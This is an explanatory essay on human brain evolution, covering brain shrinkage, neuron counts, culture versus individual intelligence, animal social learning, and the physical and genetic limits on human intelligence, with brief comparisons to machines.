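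Human brains may have shrunk in the last few thousand years. DeSilva and colleagues found that brain size began to fall sharply about 3,000 years ago, at a rate that implies a loss of about 11% since then. They suggest that large brains became less worthwhile because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored by others, as ants rely on their colony.

In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) object that more than half of the skulls date from the last 100 years, while only 23 are between 1,000 and 5,000 years old. To keep the recent skulls from dominating, they replaced the individual *Homo sapiens* skulls with averages for each century. They found no decline in brain size over the last 30,000 or 300,000 years.

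The reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, objects that this method can give one odd skull as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled century. With revised data, the average was 1,458 ml before the end of the ice age, compared with about 1,330 ml today. Nineteen earlier studies had reported an average decline of 8.5%. The fossil sample could still be unrepresentative, but even if every fossil were male, that would explain only about 75 ml of the nearly 130 ml gap, because men's skulls hold only about 150 ml more than women's. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the recent fall in body weight would reduce brain volume by only 22 ml.

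Some decline therefore seems likely, but the date of 3,000 years ago is poorly supported, and the proposed cause, complex societies, has even less support. One of the nineteen studies found a decline of about 10% in skulls from East Asia and Australia. Aboriginal Australians had no cities or writing before colonisation, so if their brains shrank too, complex societies can't be the whole explanation. A decline also wouldn't show that people have become less intelligent. DeSilva told Live Science in *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking* that brain size is only weakly related to intelligence in humans.

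### Small brains in recent hominins

While brains grew in our lineage, other hominins had brains a third the size of ours. *Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain may have shrunk along with its body, as often happens to large mammals on islands. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that descent from a typical *Homo erectus* would require an unusually large reduction in brain size unless *Homo floresiensis* weighed only about 16 kilograms. Descent from an earlier, smaller-brained hominin is easier to explain.

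Archaeologists have found stone tools with *Homo floresiensis* remains, and most accept that the species made them. The idea that its ancestors navigated to Flores is more speculative, since a storm or tsunami could have carried a few individuals there on floating vegetation.

*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it buried its dead, used fire and engraved cave walls. Critics replied that the bones could have reached the chambers without burial, and that nobody had shown the engravings and traces of fire to be as old as the bones. If the claims are right, a brain of about 500 ml could support behaviour that many archaeologists had associated with much larger brains. The bones alone show that small-brained hominins survived long after larger brains had evolved, so selection did not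 favour larger brains in every hominin lineage, even within *Homo*.

### Three explanations of the plateau

A strict physical limit is the simplest explanation for why brains stopped growing at an average of about 1,460 ml, but it is wrong because some people have had much larger brains. If volumes today are normally distributed around 1,330 ml with a standard deviation of 145 ml, as the estimates in *Human brains have shrunk* suggest, about one adult in 200 has a volume above 1,700 ml. Some late Neanderthals were in that range too. Larger brains could still become steadily more harmful as birth grows riskier and signals have further to travel, but whether selection favored them would then depend on how that harm compared with the benefits.

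The second explanation is that brains stopped growing when the disadvantages of a slightly larger brain matched its advantages. This fits the very slow net growth, the similar brain sizes of Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, and the survival of small-brained species where conditions differed. But it may fit too easily, because almost any brain size could be a balance of some kind. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how many extra children a slightly larger brain brought a hominin, and how many it prevented.

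The third explanation is that culture lets people rely on others' knowledge, so they need to discover and remember less themselves. This could explain a recent decline, but it is less convincing for the plateau, which began long before writing or farming and also occurred in Neanderthals. Culture can also favor larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that it did so by giving young people more to learn. Either way, culture changes the advantages of a larger brain, so this explanation is a special case of the balance.

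The skulls can rule out a strict limit at the present average, but they can't show how much culture contributed to the balance. A better test of culture's role would use many well-dated skulls from single regions. Farming and cities arose at different times in different places, so if culture caused brains to shrink, the decline should have started at different times too.

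## Do humans differ from chimpanzees in their brains or in their culture?

We can't tell from a skull what its owner knew, so the best evidence about brains and culture comes from comparing people with living animals, especially chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 ml, less than a third the size of ours. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks and crack nuts with stones, but no group has ever made a bow and arrow. The larger human brain may make each person far cleverer than a chimpanzee, or each person may be only somewhat cleverer, with most of the gap coming from knowledge that people inherit from earlier generations.

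### Counting neurons

Neurons are hard to count because their density varies greatly across the brain. In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by turning brains into a uniform liquid. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the procedure. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They then stain a sample and count the nuclei under a microscope. If one microlitre contains 1,000 nuclei and there is a litre of liquid, the tissue had a billion cells. A second stain marks a protein in the nuclei of neurons, which gives the share of the cells that were neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but they are too rare to change the total much.

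According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, neuron counts showed that different orders of mammals pack their neurons differently, which makes brain volume a misleading measure. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a rodent with ten times as many neurons as another rodent has a brain about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. Among primates, the same difference in neuron number makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. She estimates that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, more than four times the weight of a sperm whale's brain.

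The human brain follows the same scaling rule as other primate brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with 86 billion neurons, and a typical ratio of neurons in the cerebellum to neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain. It stands out for its number of neurons, about three times as many as in a gorilla or an orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

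*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives the elephant figures below, which come from one adult male. The chimpanzee total is Herculano-Houzel's estimate from the primate rule. The chimpanzee cortex figure is twice the number of neurons that Christine Collins and colleagues counted in half of one chimpanzee's cortex in 2016. The raven figures come from a 2016 survey of birds by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. Birds have no neocortex, so the last column gives the number of neurons in the raven's pallium.

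| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 28 billion | 7.4 billion |
| African elephant | 4,620 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined best predicts cognitive ability. By that measure, an elephant should be far cleverer than a person. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues concluded that the neurons in the cortex are what matter, and that the elephant's enormous cerebellum probably serves its trunk or its low-frequency calls. That is plausible, but they revised the hypothesis to fit the elephant, so the elephant can't also count as a test of it.

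Whales are a better test. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated from thin slices of tissue that the cortex of a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as ours. Herculano-Houzel expects whales to have far fewer than humans, based on their hoofed relatives. If Mortensen's figure is right, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain why humans have technology and whales don't. The human figure is also inexact. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three sets of counts with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

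Neuron counts do help explain how birds with small brains can be clever. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. But a raven's forebrain still has only about a sixth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex.

### Brain size and test scores

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two tests that Evan MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. In one, an animal learned to find food in a certain place, watched the experimenter move the food, and then had to resist searching the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. Absolute brain volume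 best predicted how well a species did, while the size of its social groups predicted little.

Monkeys and apes account for most of this result. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that the correlation between brain size and performance is statistically significant among them (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). A p-value measures how easily chance could produce a result, so the low value for monkeys and apes doesn't show how much brain size matters.

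Animals with small brains can also do well on these tests. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits took the food correctly from the transparent tube in 80% of trials. That is almost as often as crows and apes, though a great tit's brain is about a thousandth the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which the tube test requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is much more demanding. The tube test may be too easy to separate very clever animals from moderately clever ones.

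Other measures give a stronger link. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) finds a correlation of 0.69 between a primate species' brain size and the number of times researchers have reported it learning socially. After allowing for shared ancestry, the correlation falls to 0.36, which means that brain size accounts for about 13% of the variation. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* notes that among 39 species of carnivores, those with larger brains for their body size were better at solving a problem, but it also calls the link between brain size and cognition highly controversial.

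Among people the correlation is weaker still. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019, in a single sample of over 13,000. With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ, and an extra 145 ml (about one standard deviation) goes with 3.6 more points on average. Extending that trend down to 400 ml, roughly the volume of a chimpanzee's brain, would predict an IQ of about 77. People with an IQ of 77 can talk, cook and hold down a job, which no chimpanzee can do, so the relationship between brain volume and IQ among people can't by itself explain the difference between the species.

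### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Small changes in development could have given humans their extra neurons. Stem cells in the fetal brain multiply before they produce neurons, so one extra round of division can double the final number. The human cortex has about 2.2 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, a difference that little more than one extra round could produce.

The best-studied candidate is *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that no other living species has. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene (*Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*). The copy began to affect the brain only when a single letter of its DNA changed from C to G (*The Gliocentric Brain*). Neanderthals also had the gene, as did their extinct relatives, the Denisovans.

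Several teams have put *ARHGAP11B* into animals that lack it. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that in mouse embryos the gene increased the number of basal progenitors, a kind of dividing cell that helps build a large cortex, and that the normally smooth cortex folded in half of the cases. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that in ferrets the gene lengthened the period in which neurons form and added neurons to the upper layers of the cortex. Marmoset fetuses with the gene had a larger, folded cortex. The researchers ended those pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

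Another team used organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, and blocking it in human organoids reduced them to the chimpanzee level, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. This is better evidence than the animal experiments because it shows the effects of both adding and blocking the gene, in the two species being compared. But organoids lack blood vessels and never grow into brains.

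In 2018, teams led by David Haussler in California and Pierre Vanderhaeghen in Belgium described a family of human-specific genes called *NOTCH2NL*, which keep stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. People who lack the stretch of DNA around these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, though the stretch also contains other genes. Another gene, *SRGAP2C*, affects how neurons connect. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice given this gene had more connections between neurons in the cortex and were faster to learn a task that required telling sensations apart.

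Researchers tested learning in the *SRGAP2C* mice, which is unusual in this field. Most of this research measures cells, so it explains how the human cortex could have grown but not what the extra neurons do for thought.

### Toddlers and apes

If extra neurons improved thinking in general, children should beat apes at every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world and included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Six were about other individuals and included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

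The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and both ape species got between 33 and 36%. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so their similar scores on the physical tasks are good evidence against a general human advantage, at least at that age. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special social skills that develop early and allow children to learn from the people around them.

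Toddlers and chimpanzees tie on tests of how well they understand the physical world, but human adults understand it far better than either. That later advantage could come from a brain that takes longer to mature or from years of being taught, and testing toddlers can't show which.

The gap in social skills may also be smaller than it looked. The experimenters were human, so the children, unlike the apes, were reading the gestures of their own species. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later evidence that chimpanzees direct information towards group members who lack it. Eighteen macaques and baboons did about as well on the same test battery as the great apes, despite having much smaller brains, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did too. Either brain size matters little for these skills or the battery is too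 crude to measure its effect.

### Knowledge that no one could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people depend on cumulative culture to survive and are not especially good at surviving by intelligence alone. Cumulative culture is learned knowledge that people pass on and improve until no one could have invented it alone.

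One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground and baked. The explorers ate it too, but they skipped some of the steps in preparing it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and both leaders wasted away while eating several pounds of it a day. John King, who went to live with the Yandruwandha, survived.

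Manioc, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, shows why intelligence alone may not be enough to work out how to prepare food safely. Some varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the root, and leave part of it for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can do serious harm over years. Someone who experimented sensibly would probably drop the extra steps and never connect that change with an illness that appeared much later. People who faithfully copy their elders are better protected, even if they don't know why the method works.

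Groups can also lose knowledge without any change in their brains. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated people in northwest Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and taught them how.

Henrich uses a thought experiment to explain why the size of a group matters. Suppose each person has a chance *i* of inventing something useful in a lifetime. Those who don't can try to copy it from *f* friends, and each attempt succeeds with chance *c* if that friend has the invention. The share of people *p* who end up with it then settles where

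p = i + (1 − i) · [1 − (1 − c·p)^f]

In a hypothetical population of "geniuses", one person in ten comes up with an invention, but each person has only one friend to copy from. In a population of "butterflies", one in a thousand comes up with it, but each has ten friends. If half of all attempts at copying succeed, 99.9% of the butterflies end up with the invention, compared with 18% of the geniuses, even though the butterflies are a hundred times less likely to invent it themselves.

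Others give more weight to individual reasoning. Steven Pinker, following John Tooby and Irven DeVore, argues that people overcome the defences of plants and animals by working out causes and effects, and then share the results through language. Hunters who track an animal from a few bent stems are reasoning. The story of Burke and Wills shows that intelligent adults can die without local knowledge, but it doesn't show that culture alone separates humans from chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee that grew up among the Yandruwandha would not have learned to prepare nardoo.

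### A model of brains and culture

If knowledge is so valuable, it could have caused larger brains to evolve. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues simulated this idea with a model that includes culture, which González-Forero and Gardner's energy model left out.

The model begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, each with a small brain and no knowledge. Brain size limits how much an individual can know. An individual learner acquires knowledge in proportion to its brain size. A social learner acquires a fraction *τ* of what its parent knows, and may later copy a more knowledgeable member of the group. Both kinds of learning include some random variation, so a social learner occasionally ends up knowing more than the individual it copied.

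In the model, a larger brain makes an individual more likely to die before reproducing. For an individual with brain size *b* and no knowledge, the probability is *b*²/10,000, which is 25% for a brain of size 50 and 100% for a brain of size 100. Knowledge reduces that risk, and groups that know more can support more members. Each version of the model ran for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years.

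In most runs, individuals kept learning mainly on their own. Copying is useless when nobody knows anything worth copying, and a social learner with a larger brain than its parents has no extra knowledge to store in it. But in a few runs, individual learners built up enough knowledge to make copying worthwhile. Copying then let knowledge accumulate, and increases in knowledge and brain size reinforced each other.

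For this take-off to be likely, copying had to be very accurate, reproduction had to be spread fairly evenly among individuals, ancestors had to be moderately good at learning alone, and knowledge had to improve survival greatly. Accuracy mattered most. If each generation copies 75% of what the last one knew and nobody adds anything, about 6% is left after ten generations, compared with 90% if each copies 99%. In runs that began with social learners, the take-off happened under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy (*τ*) was above 0.85, but *τ* had to be close to 1 in the more realistic runs that began with individual learners.

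The model's match with real animals is mixed. Among its social learners, brain size and group size correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.48 to 0.61 that earlier work found in primates. But DeCasien and colleagues found no such link in a larger sample, so the agreement may not support the model. Brain size and the length of the juvenile period correlate at only 0.17 among these learners, compared with 0.61 in real primates. Muthukrishna and colleagues explain that their measure is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period.

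*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that this kind of feedback works with almost any skill that is difficult, learned from others and good for reproduction, such as making tools or attracting mates. This generality makes the hypothesis compatible with most of its rivals, but also hard to refute.

### What animals can learn from each other

Many animals have culture, in the sense that they learn habits from one another. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade other macaques were washing theirs in the sea, perhaps for the taste of salt. Improvements can also build up. Pairs of homing pigeons found shorter routes when experimenters kept replacing one bird in each pair with a newcomer, although a single pigeon could in principle have found the best route alone.

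Some researchers think that all ape culture consists of skills that each animal reinvents for itself. On their view, chimpanzees draw one another's attention to tools and places, but any chimpanzee could work out the skills alone. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reviews experiments in which captive chimpanzees with nobody to copy reinvented much of what others had learned socially. To refute this view, experimenters need a skill that chimpanzees can learn from others but don't invent on their own.

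van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tried to find one. They gave two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, drop the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months nobody managed it. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and no ball ever turned up inside them. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months 14 more chimpanzees learned the trick.

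The chimpanzees varied widely in how readily they learned. One called Rachel learned after watching nine successes and then worked the box 926 times, while Renate watched 406 successes and never learned. Chimpanzees that had watched more successes tended to learn sooner, which suggests that watching made the difference. However, the researchers had also moved the box to the edge of the enclosure for this stage and handed out the peanuts themselves, which may have helped. They accept that the chimpanzees may have learned what to use and where, without copying the actions.

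On the same day, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To reach sugar water in a box, their bees had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrator bees learned only because the experimenters put a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that reward.

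All five bees had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and a bee following close behind would have made nearly the same movement. It may not have needed to understand what the other bee was doing. A bumblebee has only about a million neurons, so an animal doesn't need a human brain to learn something from others that it would not discover alone.

In both experiments, though, humans came up with the difficult invention, and neither the chimpanzees nor the bees then improved on it. Such improvements make culture cumulative. Chimpanzees may also have trouble learning harder skills. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four captive chimpanzees were shown how to make and use sharp stone flakes, a technology hominins had over two million years ago, and none of them learned it.

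### How far can brains and culture be separated?

Henrich's butterflies do so well because half their attempts to copy succeed. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded, the share of butterflies with the invention would fall from 99.9% to 0.2%, while about 10% of the geniuses would still have it. Having many friends helps only those who can learn from them, so culture can't entirely replace individual ability.

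Muthukrishna and colleagues' model has the same feature. They treat the accuracy of copying as a fixed number, which they say stands for abilities such as imitation, teaching and understanding what others think. The condition that matters most for a cultural take-off therefore depends partly on individual brains, and they assume it without explaining it.

An experiment by Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues in 2012 suggests that the important abilities are teaching, copying and sharing. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the last and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin had after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught each other,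 copied each other's actions and gave away some of their rewards, and the children who did more of this got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of it.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the underlying difference is "shared intentionality", the ability and the wish to pursue goals together and share experiences. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* objects that natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, so the cooperation that this ability makes possible today doesn't explain why the ability first evolved in our ancestors and not in the ancestors of chimpanzees.

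The original difference may have been quite small. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis by the psychologist Christian Kliesch. A young chimpanzee can soon explore for itself, but a human baby is alert long before it can walk, so it spends months watching the people who look after it and may go on learning from people for the rest of its life. If this is right, slow motor development explains part of what others attribute to a special social faculty.

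Giving a chimpanzee a human upbringing is the most direct way to hold culture constant. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua in their home alongside their baby son, Donald. At first Gua did better than Donald at many tasks, but she never learned to speak, and he began to copy her food barks. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. Because chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech, later chimpanzees were taught hand signs instead. They learned a hundred or more, but none used them to learn as a child does. Human culture therefore isn't enough to produce human abilities without something in the human brain.

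Among humans, however, accumulated knowledge must explain most of the difference between an early *Homo sapiens* and a modern engineer, because nearly all technology appeared after brain size levelled off. Anyone who uses the rise of humans to predict a sudden jump in AI ability therefore has to say whether they mean the rise of the brain or the much later rise of technology.

Brains and culture probably shaped each other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to each. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. We would expect this if opportunities to learn from others had favoured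 better brains in general. But this is only one pair of species, and they also differ in other ways, such as their food supply in the wild.

Deaf children in Nicaragua came close to showing what human brains can do with little culture. Until the late 1970s, most of them grew up apart from one another and communicated with their families only through improvised gestures. When new schools in Managua brought them together, the teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, but the children developed their own sign language in the playground and on the buses. It became more systematic as younger children learned it from older ones.

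## Is human intelligence close to a limit?

Deaf children in Managua created a language with only ordinary human brains and one another's company. A much better brain might do things no group of people ever could, or there might be little left to gain. Biologists know a good deal about what keeps brains from improving, so we can ask whether the same obstacles would apply to machines.

### What holds a brain back

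An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans spend about 9% of their energy on their brains, less than half the human share, and still have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Doubling the size of the human brain would take about 410 more kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in 100 grams of sugar. Foragers would have struggled to find that much extra food, but anyone near a supermarket can get it easily.

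Communication uses about four-fifths of the cortex's energy. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. The fastest axons in the body carry signals at about 120 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross a 15-centimetre brain, while light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres in the same time.

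Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that among mammals the volume of white matter, which is mostly axons, grows as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter. Thinner axons would save space, but they are unreliable. An axon sends a signal by opening tiny protein channels, and heat alone sometimes opens one by accident. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

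All of the brain's 20 watts end up as heat. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain each minute and comes out roughly 0.4°C warmer. A brain that used twice the power would need twice the blood flow to stay as cool, and neurons begin to fail a few degrees above normal body temperature.

Birth and childhood also limit brain size. A baby's head is about 9.5 centimetres across, and the narrowest part of the mother's pelvis is often only about half a centimetre wider. Most human brain growth therefore happens after birth, which makes childhood long and means children need a lot of food. At about age five, the brain uses about two-thirds of a child's resting energy. Young hunter-gatherers typically eat more food than they produce until they are 18 or 20.

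| Constraint | Which minds it binds |
|---|---|
| Birth canal | only animals born through a pelvis |
| Length of childhood | only minds that must each learn from the beginning; people can copy trained software in minutes |
| Energy | every physical mind, but a large data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain |
| Signal speed | every physical mind, but the limit is the speed of light |
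| Wiring volume | every physical mind, but a machine need not fit inside a skull |
| Heat | every physical mind; erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Noise | every mind with very small parts, including computer chips |

Researchers disagree about how close the brain is to physical limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has estimated that its computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that no ordinary computer could do the same work reliably on a millionth of the brain's energy. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses (the contacts between neurons) on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A million-fold cut would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only about 30 times the minimum for erasing a single bit. The argument may be right,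 but it concerns only energy efficiency, and a machine no more efficient than a brain could still do more by using more power.

### Why evolution has not made us cleverer

If more intelligence were better, natural selection should perhaps have supplied it already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this thought into a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to improve on human nature must answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They take the question seriously because doctors often do harm even when only trying to repair the body. They accept three kinds of answer, each of which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) develop further in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

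Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. Food is now plentiful in much of the world, surgeons deliver about one baby in five by caesarean section, and a slow childhood is far safer than it was. A drug that made a child's brain grow for slightly longer would pass the test, because its disadvantages mattered much more to our ancestors than to us. The benefit might be small, though, since brain volume is only weakly related to IQ among people. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do worse on the test. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so cutting it could cause harm that plentiful food would not prevent.

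People may also want things that selection never favoured, such as contraceptives and perhaps skill at higher mathematics. Robin Hanson writes in *Whence Better Brains?* that more intelligent people today tend to have fewer children by choice. If so, selection may currently be acting against a trait that most parents would want for their children.

Finally, some useful changes may have been out of evolution's reach, since no animal could grow a silicon chip, for example. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix persists for this reason, because a smaller one becomes infected more easily. And evolution is slow. A rare variant that raises fitness by 0.1% can take about 230,000 years to reach half the population.

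The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use much the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation. Scientific American takes this as a sign that evolution has little left to improve. But these circuits are all made of neurons. Their similarity suggests that evolution has found what works well with that material, and engineers can use others.

That last point is enough to answer the challenge for machines. In people, an improvement that passes the test can still be hard to make. Bostrom and colleagues think a reduced appetite for fat and sugar would pass, but they note that heavy investment in treating obesity had brought limited success.

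### How far could human genes go?

Human intelligence might rise a long way without a new kind of brain. Thousands of genetic variants affect it, each by a tiny amount. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied the DNA of three million people and found 3,952 variants linked to years of schooling, a rough stand-in for intelligence. A score based on DNA predicted 12 to 16% of the variation in schooling, although part of that link reflects family background, since it weakens when researchers compare siblings.

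Many such variants are probably harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. A harmful variant becomes more common until selection removes copies as fast as mutation creates them, which biologists call mutation–selection balance. If new copies arise at a rate μ and each carrier loses a fraction *s* of its offspring, the variant settles at a frequency of about μ/*s*. A mutation that arises in one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation and reduces carriers' offspring by 1% would settle at about one copy in 1,000. Because a brain depends on thousands of genes, everyone carries many slightly harmful variants, and would even if selection had favoured intelligence in every generation. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues identified eight genes in which rare, damaging variants are associated with lower scores on cognitive tests.

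*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants, mostly rare and harmful, account for ordinary differences in intelligence. If one person in ten has the harmful version of each, an average person has 1,000 harmful versions, and someone three standard deviations above average (about one person in 740) has about 900. By the same calculation, a person with none would be more than 30 standard deviations above average. Hsu's own figure is about 100, because he simplifies the calculation by ignoring how rare the harmful versions are. Among eight billion people, probably nobody is much more than six standard deviations above average.

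The estimate of 10,000 variants came from data on only a few thousand people, and Hsu reports that the statistical noise was somewhat larger than the signal. Later work makes a number of that size more believable, at least for height. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues found 12,111 variants linked to height in a study of 5.4 million people.

Breeders have taken other species far beyond their original range. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the starting population had 4 to 6% oil, and after 100 generations one line had 20% and another had 1%. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who put the gap between the lines at 32 times the original standard deviation, with about 25 of those standard deviations upward. *Quantitative Genetics in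 the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the gap, none of them more than 2%. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* describes how the maize responded quickly when breeders reversed the direction of selection in the low lines after 48 generations, so even intense selection had not used up the variation.

Height shows why this arithmetic can't be applied to every trait. Hsu estimates that height also depends on about 10,000 variants. By the same arithmetic, a man with no height-reducing variants would be about four metres tall. He would weigh about twelve times as much as an ordinary man of the same proportions, but his bones would have only about five times the cross-section. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall. He walked with leg braces, one of which caused the infection that killed him at 22.

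Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects of the variants simply add up. In his example, data from living people can test this assumption only between about 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, but he extends it to zero. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, explains that animal breeders also rely on a model with unrealistic assumptions and that it usually works well. But when he and his colleagues applied it to selection experiments on mice, it predicted changes in body fat very well and changes in food intake rather poorly. Breeders can tolerate such errors because they measure each new generation. Hill also cites evidence that traits closely tied to fitness respond faster to selection for lower values than for higher ones.

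Side effects could build up too. Some variants that lower intelligence may persist because they help in other ways. Bostrom and colleagues mention a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood. Meat chickens from a 2005 breed weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as those from a 1957 breed, but fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems.

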